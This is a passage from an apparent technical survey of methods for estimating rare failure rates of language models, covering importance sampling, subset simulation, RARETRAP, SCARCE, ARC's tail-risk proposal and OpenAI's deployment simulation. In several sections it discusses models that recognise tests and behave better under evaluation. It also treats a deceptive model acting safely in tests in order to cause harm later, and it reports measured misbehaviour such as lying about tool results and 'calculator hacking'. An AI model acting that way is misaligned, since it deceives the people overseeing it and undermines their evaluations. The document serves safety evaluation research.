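*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies a similar projection to models fine-tuned to avoid a particular failure. ALE uses the model before fine-tuning as the less safe version. If that model also fails too rarely, ALE continues past it in the same direction, away from the fine-tuned model, until failures become common.

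A tester also has to decide how far to shift the mixture toward the less safe model, since the straight line bends once most answers fail. ALE chooses a point by measuring how far the mixture's token probabilities have moved from those of the model before fine-tuning, which requires sampling answers but not judging them. It then judges a single batch of 1,024 answers at that point, and the share that fail gives the height of the line. To find the slope of the log failure rate, ALE calculates how fast the log probability of each failing answer changes as the mixture changes, then averages the results.

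All the tests used versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote short pieces of code. In one, the model had to compare two secret tokens and failed if it used a plain equality check, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates. Some of the 41 were as low as a few in 100,000. With the same number of verdicts, ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four mixtures, as in logit path extrapolation.

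ALE mainly reduces the number of answers that must be judged. For 29 of the failure rates, it used about 14,300 judged answers, while importance sampling with Angell and colleagues' selection rule used 56,100. But ALE also generated about 36,000 answers to locate the measuring point, so the two methods ran the model almost equally often. ALE therefore helps a lot if people judge the answers, but only a little if a quick program does.

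These experiments also show that importance sampling can fail badly when the substitute does not reproduce the tested model's failures. In one coding task, the model failed in 1.2 of every 10,000 answers, and none of its failing programs appeared among the substitute's. Two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. In another task with little overlap, ALE was eight times too low and importance sampling about 20 times too low. Projecting the trend is therefore less vulnerable to kinds of failure missing from the substitute, but it can still be inaccurate. When the overlap was nearly complete, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and ALE was once five times too high. The tester cannot check the overlap beforehand, because that requires a collection of the tested model's own failures.

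The rarest failures also depended on how the test defined failure. In the task where ALE was eight times too low, every program that failed in the direct count used a safe method of reading files but mishandled one error. These programs failed the security test without showing the flaw it was meant to detect.

### Iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues train the substitute instead of adjusting or mixing existing models. They train it on a graded signal related to the failure, so training can begin before anyone has seen an example of the failure, and a penalty keeps the substitute close to the tested model. They checked the method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly by estimating how often a particular token appeared in the output, because they could calculate reliable reference rates down to one in a billion. For rates below one in 10 million, the method, including training, took on average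 over 800 times less computation than random testing. For a three-word sequence that occurred about once in 400 outputs, it took about 60 times more computation than random testing.

The large savings come from events for which an informative signal was easy to construct, and it is not yet known whether they extend to harmful answers. Yang and colleagues warn that a signal favouring only some forms of a failure can make the others harder to find. Similar weights among the sampled failures do not rule this out, because the missing forms would have had the largest weights.

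### From answers to prompts

The reweighting formula also works for prompts, where P is the probability of a prompt in the original distribution and Q is its probability in the new one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the formula to small language models that always choose the most likely next token, and importance sampling beat random sampling.

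The method of Wu and Hilton requires a formally specified distribution of inputs. A language model gives the exact probability of each answer, but no one can calculate the exact probability that a real user will send a particular prompt. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of users to provide those probabilities. The estimate would then describe simulated users, and its accuracy for real users would depend on how closely the simulation matched them.

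If a less safe version gives a harmful answer, the tester can calculate how likely the tested model is to give exactly the same one. But the tester still has to run a prompt that made a less safe version fail on the tested model, as with starting conditions that defeated DeepMind's weaker agents. Both approaches can miss a kind of failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026) add in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that failures found by one search method may not carry over to another.

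Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a tester also has to choose between trying new prompts and rerunning old ones. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none. Running 10,000 different prompts once each finds a failure 63% of the time, while running 100 prompts 100 times each finds one 47% of the time. New prompts are therefore better if finding them takes no compute. If finding each one takes as much compute as 100 runs, running it 100 times instead of once roughly doubles the compute spent on it but makes it 63 times as likely to reveal a failure. Angell and colleagues make the same point about compute-heavy searches for adversarial prompts, and suggest using estimated harm probabilities to guide them. Such estimates can rank two prompts even when neither has produced a harmful answer in testing.

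## Searching prompts with a graded severity score

If the judge grades how severe each response is, a tester can approach a failure in steps. Yu and Qian's algorithm does this with falling thresholds and a classifier. Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, does it without a classifier and also estimates the failure rate.

### How subset simulation works

Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, wanted to know how often rare events such as strong earthquakes make a structure fail. They write a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a response counts as a failure if its severity score is at least 100 (a higher score is worse here, the reverse of Yu and Qian's scale). With intermediate thresholds at 40 and 70,

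P(score ≥ 100) = P(score ≥ 40) × P(score ≥ 70, given ≥ 40) × P(score ≥ 100, given ≥ 70).

Each factor is large enough to measure with a small sample. In the usual version, which Beck and Zuev (2015) describe in *Rare Event Simulation*, the search chooses the thresholds as it goes and keeps a tenth of the inputs at each level:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random and score them.
2. Set a threshold that only the worst 100 exceed.
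3. Starting from those 100, generate 900 more inputs that also exceed the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the inputs are failures.

For p = one in a million, subset simulation needs five thresholds to reach the worst one in 100,000 inputs, and about a tenth of the inputs at the sixth level fail. It uses 1,000 queries at the first level and 900 at each of the other five, or 5,500 in total. Random testing needs a million queries on average to find one failure. If the failure were a million times rarer, subset simulation would take 12 levels and 10,900 queries. The number of queries it needs grows with log(1/p), while the number for random testing grows with 1/p.

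By Beck and Zuev's formula, an estimate from 5,500 queries has a standard error of about half the estimate. Reducing the error to 10% of the estimate takes about 130,000 queries. Random testing needs 100 million for the same precision, about 800 times as many. For a fixed precision, the number of queries grows with the square of log(1/p), or at worst its cube, because errors from the separate levels add up.

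Subset simulation needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure, and a way to generate new inputs above each level's score threshold without distorting their original probabilities. Engineers describe an input as a list of random numbers, so they can create a new one by changing each number slightly, favouring likelier values. If the new input's score exceeds the threshold, they add it to the sample. Otherwise, they count the old input again. Very small changes produce near-copies, and large changes usually produce inputs that score below the threshold, so both make the sample less informative.

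### RARETRAP: from random numbers to prompts

Prompts are text, not lists of random numbers, and changing one word can alter a prompt completely. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, address this with RARETRAP, a method that builds each prompt from 200 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, using the token embeddings of a small "surrogate" language model. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a token.

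For each of 40 positions in the prompt, RARETRAP applies a fixed rotation to the 200 numbers and maps them to a point in the surrogate's embedding space. It scales the points to match the average and spread of the real embeddings, then puts the token nearest to each point into the prompt. The tester sends the resulting text to the tested model and scores the response, which requires no access to the model's internals. This method gives every prompt a definite probability, and a small change to the 200 numbers usually produces a related prompt.

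Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for two failures that have natural severity scores. One is an overlong answer of at least 20,000 tokens, scored by length. The other is extreme repetition, scored by how few of the answer's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. They tested the commercial models only for overlong answers.

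The table gives some results for overlong answers, all with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Tested model | Estimated share of prompts | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 |

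The headline figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" comes from cases where the failure was common. RARETRAP first scores 200 random prompts and stops if at least 20 fail. It stopped there in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, so those results come from ordinary random testing. The other 24 tests used two to four levels.

Even the rarest failures were too common to show a large saving in queries. At Claude's rate of 0.034%, random testing would find an overlong answer after about 3,000 queries on average, while RARETRAP used 3,700. RARETRAP estimates the rate more precisely, however, because 3,700 random prompts would contain only about one failure. By Beck and Zuev's formula, random testing would need about seven times as many queries to match RARETRAP's precision.

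In the four test settings where Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with random testing, the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from random testing. They have not validated the method at much lower probabilities. They also warn that ties can bias the estimates, for instance when many answers have the same length.

The probabilities also depend heavily on the surrogate. NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. The method does not make the prompts resemble what users write, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of them with a safety filter. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how common the failures are in deployment. A developer can use the figures to compare models on the same set of artificial prompts.

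### Learning the score from known failures

Length and repetition are easy to measure, but most harms have no natural scale. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from examples that people or a program have labelled as failures or passes. They convert each example to an embedding and measure how close a new example is to the known failures. Subset simulation then uses that closeness as its severity score.

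They first tested SCARCE on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A failure was a small change to an image that made a classifier misread the digit. Across 100 images, the failure rate averaged about 0.4%, high enough to measure by random testing. An existing version of subset simulation overestimated this average by a factor of 2.4, and its mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times that of SCARCE.

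SCARCE was more accurate than the existing method, but its most accurate version used more queries, about 667,000 compared with 447,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the existing method's errors to a badly chosen threshold, so a better threshold might have removed much of the difference in accuracy.

For language models, they estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives unsafe answers when a small share of its users are trying to get them. The score came from the internal activity of a second model, Llama Guard, which also judged the answers. Estimates made with the best score differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, compared with 56.6% for the kind of score they carried over from MNIST.

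These failures were rare only because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users were adversarial. In the adversarial conversations, the model gave unsafe answers 5–25% of the time. They multiplied this rate by the assumed share of adversarial users, which was one in 1,000 in the hardest case of the main test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SCARCE can find an unsafe answer that occurs once in 100,000 adversarial conversations.

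The estimates also need a correction, because some high-scoring answers are safe and some unsafe answers do not score high. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a high score, half of the high-scoring answers are unsafe, and 80% of all unsafe answers have high scores. The rate of unsafe answers is then 0.001 × 0.5/0.8, or one in 1,600. The 80% is recall on failures, which a tester can measure only with a representative set of known failures. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from one set of adversarial conversations to another, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction with labelled examples from the new set reduced the error to 2.93%.

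Even the 2.6% figure is hard to interpret. The reference rates had 95% confidence intervals of about ±28%, so an independent estimate would typically differ from them by more than 10%. The much closer match suggests that the correction and the reference rates used some of the same data.

### When the score points the wrong way

A severity score can lead the search away from most of the failures, whether it is learned or designed by a person. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives examples of this for engineers. In one, a system has two parts, each under a load that follows a standard normal distribution. The first part fails if its load exceeds 4, which causes about 32 failures per million trials, and the second fails if its load exceeds 5, which causes only about 0.3.

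The score measures how close the system is to failing. It rises slowly with the load on the first part until that load reaches 3.5 and then quickly, whereas for the second part it rises quickly until the load reaches 2 and then slowly. As a result, more than 99% of the inputs that pass an intermediate threshold have a high load on the second part. The search concentrates on these inputs and usually stops exploring the first part altogether. It then reports a failure rate of about 0.3 per million, roughly a hundredth of the true rate.

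The same could happen with a language model. Suppose a tester wants to find answers that give dangerous instructions and scores them partly by how hostile they sound. Hostile answers score highly from the start, while a polite answer scores close to zero unless it contains the instructions. If most of the dangerous answers are polite, then at the first threshold the search discards the prompts that lead to them.

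A search can miss failures even when the score is sensible. In another of Breitung's examples, four equally likely failure regions lie in different directions. Of 50 runs with 500 inputs per level, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found just one. The output gives no sign that a region is missing. Breitung therefore recommends subset simulation only where a separate method can confirm the result.

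Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) tried to fix this problem in *Branching Subset Simulation*, which modifies the method because the shape of the input space or of the score can stop it from exploring properly. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe multiple failure regions as a prominent challenge. Testers of language models will probably face it too, since unrelated prompts can cause the same kind of failure.

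### When harm is all-or-nothing

If responses are scored only as pass or fail, subset simulation has no near misses to guide its search and becomes random testing, as the cross-entropy method did in DeepMind's setting.

The cross-entropy method can still help if failures are common enough to appear in the first batches and share recognisable features. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it on three models that almost never fail at simple maths problems. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy.) They wrote nine problem templates with blanks for names and numbers, and made about 100,000 problems from each. They counted a model as failing a problem if the majority vote among several of its answers was wrong.

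The failures clustered around particular numbers. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and in another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

The search starts by filling the blanks at random. After each of ten rounds, it makes the values that appeared in failed problems more likely. Kim and colleagues then use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution, with 10–50% of the draws still coming from that distribution.

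The method reduced the number of problems needed for a given precision by a factor of about 1 to 156. The largest reductions all came from one template with Gemini, and no other test had a reduction of more than a factor of about 17. Reductions were larger when more answers went into each vote, because voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently. Where errors were spread widely, the method did little better than random testing.

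The method still needs fairly common failures, because the sampling distribution does not change until a round contains at least one failure. Failure rates in these experiments ranged from about one in 10,000 to a few percent, and Kim and colleagues excluded cases with too few failures to study. Prompts without blanks are a harder problem, because one failure does not show which part of the prompt caused it.

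### Finding a graded signal inside the model

A model's internal activity can provide a graded score even when its output can only pass or fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), which estimates how often a particular token is a model's most likely next token. The outcome is yes or no, but every token has a logit, so the method can score how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit, with a failure occurring when that gap reaches zero.

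GA-AMLS raises the threshold in steps, as subset simulation does, but instead of the prompt it changes the 512 activations from which the model calculates its final logits. These activations vary continuously, so small changes are easy to make. To keep the changes realistic, the method first fits a probability distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs, then uses it to decide which changes to accept.

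Parulekar and Liu tested it on models with one, two and four layers, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton had measured with 4.3 billion runs for each input distribution. Importance sampling over prompts often found no input that produced the target token, so its estimate was zero. The strongest competing method, which recombines parts of recorded activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

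GA-AMLS was less biased than this rival method, although its errors varied more from token to token. It had a lower squared error in log probability at all three model sizes. The rival method scored better under measures that penalise underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the rival method.

Neither method is guaranteed to find a failing prompt, because the activations it produces may not correspond to any real text. This also makes the estimates hard to check. The experiments covered single tokens and inputs made of independent random tokens, so they don't show whether the approach works for whole answers, natural prompts or large models.

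### Estimating risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that testers should be able to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. The first of its two main reasons is that a catastrophic input may be too rare for testers to find by any search, yet users may come across it because they try more inputs or look harder.

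The second reason is that a model might behave well in tests in order to cause harm later. Suppose it almost always recognises a test, but mistakes one test in a billion for a real opportunity to do harm. A million queries would have only a 0.1% chance of catching such a mistake. A harmless model would be far less likely to take the same action, because a complex catastrophic plan is very unlikely to arise by accident. Even a rough estimate of the action's probability could therefore distinguish the two models.

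To make such an estimate, researchers would study how the model computes its output. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No search could find an example, but researchers could measure how often each feature is active on ordinary inputs.

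The weakness of this method is that it assumes the features are independent. If a single cause activates all 20 features on one input in 10,000, the true probability is at least one in 10,000. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar problem with its own proposal, which models the distribution of activations one layer at a time. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function in two layers and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that treats them as independent coin tosses predicts a match only half the time.

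The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a later result by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in which estimates made without sampling outperformed random sampling, including for some rare events. The networks in that work had random weights and simple, mathematically defined inputs, so the result does not yet extend to trained language models.

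A better estimator would still need a reliable judge and a suitable input distribution. The estimate would omit any harmful action that the judge could not recognise. A deceptive model might also act harmfully only on an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone might solve later. The Alignment Research Center hopes to cover such cases by including in the estimate any information about future inputs that is encoded in the model, but has not shown how to extract that information.

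## OpenAI's random sampling of real conversations

Most of the methods described so far make failures more common by changing the prompts or the model, so a tester who wants a failure rate has to correct for the change. OpenAI avoids this correction by drawing real conversations at random and having an unreleased model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting forecasts with how often the models misbehaved after release. It is the strongest recent case for unguided sampling, at least for testers who want to know how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

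### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known ones.
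4. Have a judge check every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The inputs come from the old model's deployment distribution, so the forecasts need no reweighting if people use the new model in much the same way. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels both the simulated and the real replies, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. A mistake it makes consistently therefore affects both rates and does not appear as a forecasting error.

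Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

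None of these failures was extremely rare. For GPT-5.4, the most common occurred about once in 310 replies and the rarest about once in 45,000. Random testing can find failures like these with a few hundred thousand queries, and the same random sample can be used for all 20 categories. A classifier trained to guide the search toward one kind of failure might not help find the other 19.

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, filing the predictions and statistical tests in advance. They expected the simulation to forecast failure rates better than two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate is unchanged from the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

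The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, and replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods.

### Simulation against prompts chosen for past failures

When a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. These figures cover only the disallowed content for which both methods made forecasts. Over all 27 changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 and the Challenging Prompts for 16. A tester also can't know before release which rates will change by a large factor.

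Three of the six large changes that the Challenging Prompts missed involved extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to the prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change, while the real rate of unsafe answers rose, fell and rose again.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
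|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | no forecast | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | no forecast | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | no forecast | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The first row shows how prompts chosen for past failures can mislead. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2, but the rate of such answers in real use hardly changed. A new model can learn to handle the prompts its predecessors failed on and still fail on others. DeepMind's researchers had the same problem when they replayed an agent's old failures.

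The simulation was closer to the actual rate in six of the nine categories that had both kinds of forecast. The overall difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count it as a confirmed prediction because they had corrected the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results. The original March forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those of either simpler method.

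This comparison is evidence against using deliberately difficult prompts to estimate failure rates, but not against using them for their intended purpose of finding failures. Nobody reweighted the prompts by how often similar ones occur in real use, as importance sampling would require.

### When assuming no change works as well

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this agreement comes from lasting differences between the categories. Fabricated facts are always much more common than extremist content, so almost any sensible forecast gets their order right. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

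The preregistered test also found no support for the claim that simulation beats assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. These included eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the nine where it changed less. Simulation has its own errors, so it can improve on the old rate only if the real change is larger than those errors.

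The test gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so a few categories largely decided the result. The simulation would have won on average if the test had left out fabricated facts, and lost by more if it had left out lying about tools.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. A forecast of no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

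To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference between those replies and the real ones must come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users ask. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without that problem the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the model through different software from that used to serve users, and they have since fixed this.

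Changes in what users ask still matter. Failure rates often varied more within one model's period of use than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

Testers outside the company don't have such conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short chats.

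### Inputs that look like tests

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The copy classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

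A copy asked to look for signs of a test may detect more of them than a model working on a task. But GPT-5.2's reasoning also mentioned, unprompted, that it was in an evaluation. This happened in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Steering a search towards failures can cause this problem by making the inputs less like what users write. Suppose a tester writes prompts that should make a failure 50 times more common than in real use, but the model recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well on those. The failure is then only five times more common, and the many passes reveal little about how the model behaves with users. Failures can mislead too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, warns that careless behaviour may come from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy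 environment.

A tester who selects real conversations loses much less realism than one who writes new ones. The experiment compared real conversations with constructed tests and did not include the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. A guiding classifier that only chooses among real conversations should therefore keep most of their realism.

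A classifier might still choose the conversations that look most like tests. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether the situations that make a model suspect a test are also the ones that matter most for safety. Someone replied that tool errors and other unexpected events can trigger this suspicion in both real and simulated use. Williams and colleagues suspect that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a classifier trained to find misbehaviour could easily favour these conversations. But if the same event would make the model suspicious in real use, its caution in the simulation is realistic.

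A model can sometimes tell that replayed work is a test, especially when it uses tools. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, guided by the original responses and a copy of the code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models.

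The replay still produced a useful comparison. The judge flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of its predecessor's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Astra did better by about the same margin in the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation. In tests built by the safety lab Apollo Research, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

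### One failure in 10 million

Random testing has the same limit with real conversations as with any other inputs. For a sample of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, the preregistered threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour was 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. The 3/N rule would give a much lower limit, about one in 230,000, but it applies only if the tester would notice a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours at once. At the threshold rate, a behaviour appears 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

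The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations. The strength of this result depends on whether the search detects everything that appears ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. In a retrospective test it did find calculator hacking, the one significant new misalignment known from these releases, but that behaviour was relatively common. The threshold is also high for a widely used product. In a service that answers 100 million requests a day, a failure just below the threshold would occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

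Random sampling is likely to miss rarer failures. A sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming and other targeted tests are still necessary for these.

As a future remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest drawing more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias with importance weights. These weights are easy to calculate for a log of real conversations. Every conversation in the log has the same chance of being drawn at random, so its weight depends only on how much the tester raised that chance.

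OpenAI has also introduced LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), a tool that picks out the data most worth evaluating. It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which are simple and take little compute to run.

Neither approach helps with failures that old conversations can't trigger. If a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, few logged requests will call for that tool, so a tester who samples only from the log will miss the failures it causes, no matter how good the classifier is.

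## Which assumptions of the bounds red-teaming breaks

The bounds on guided search assume more than an accurate classifier. Yu and Qian's proof assumes that each query returns an exact score, an input's score never changes, the tester can draw inputs uniformly, and the good inputs form a region that a simple classifier can learn. The classifier's errors must also be independent of the target, and the largest speedups require that the classifier never flag a bad input. The experiments on agents and language models met some of these conditions, usually because the researchers chose a failure or an input distribution that made those conditions easy to meet.

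| Condition | Cases that came closest | Where it fails | What replaces the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | None established it; Uesato and colleagues checked their predictor against brute-force failure rates | Unfamiliar failures, shared blind spots, repair | Random queries alongside guided ones, which limit the loss |
| One-sided errors | None; Hashimoto and colleagues guarantee the reverse, a classifier with no misses | The judge counts passes as failures | More queries, since false positives only dilute the search |
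| Graded objective | Eshra and colleagues, who scored answers by length | Harms that a judge can only pass or fail | Failures of weaker or less safe versions |
| Simple classifier family | The spheres and linear functions in the proofs | Prompts that cause one harm in unrelated ways | Recall measured on kinds of failure left out of training |
| Known input distribution | Simulators and artificial prompts | Requests from future users | Random draws from recent logs, as at OpenAI |
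| Reliable judge | Simulators that detect a fall; code that counts tokens | Harm in free text | People who recheck a sample of verdicts |
| Fixed target | Eshra and colleagues, whose tested models always chose the likeliest next token | Random answers, repairs and updates | Repeated runs, and new random tests after each change |

### Scores, inputs and targets

A tester has a graded score when code can compute one, such as the length of an answer. Judges of harm sometimes give grades too, but not every method uses them. In the study by Angell and colleagues, the judge gives each answer one of five grades between 0 and 1. Their method counts grades of 0.75 and above as harmful and ignores all other differences between grades, so it discards the near misses that a stepwise search would need.

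Uesato and colleagues use a toy model to explain how weaker agents can stand in for a graded score. The model assumes that the chance of failure is g × h, where g depends only on the starting condition, and so is the same for both agents, and h depends only on the agent. An agent that fails 1,000 times as often then supplies 1,000 times as many failures for learning g. The search only has to rank starting conditions, so it works even if the estimate of h is badly wrong.

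The input distribution is less of a problem for guided search than it appears from the proofs. A tester can estimate the size of the flagged region from a sample, without knowing the probability of each prompt. If the classifier flags 100 of 10,000 logged conversations, the region covers about 1% of the distribution. The tester can estimate this without finding any failures, but recall is much harder to measure.

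A simple classifier family can cause dependent errors. Suppose the inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and all those between 0.10 and 0.11 and between 0.80 and 0.81 fail. A classifier that can flag only one interval must either flag 71% of the line or miss half of the failures. A learner that minimises mistakes will miss half, because this gives an error rate of 1% instead of 69%. All of its errors then fall on failures. A more flexible family could flag both intervals but would need more examples.

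The target is not fixed if a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 can trigger a failure, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 answers to such a prompt. The overall failure rate is one in a million, and even a perfect classifier of prompts can raise it only to one in 1,000, because selecting prompts doesn't change how the model answers them. To raise it further, a tester also has to change how answers are sampled, for instance by drawing them from a less safe model.

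### Judge errors and one-sided error

Automated judges of harm miss some successful attacks and count some failed ones as successes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed three of these and flagged 20 others. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 and flagged six others, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and flagged 45 others. The researcher's labels are one person's judgement, so some of the disagreements may be the researcher's errors.

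When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real failures. HarmBench's six additions are 0.6% of the responses the researcher considered harmless. At that rate, randomly testing a model that fails once in a million queries would produce about 6,000 false alarms for each real failure. Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer, because attacks are designed to draw out responses close to the border of harm.

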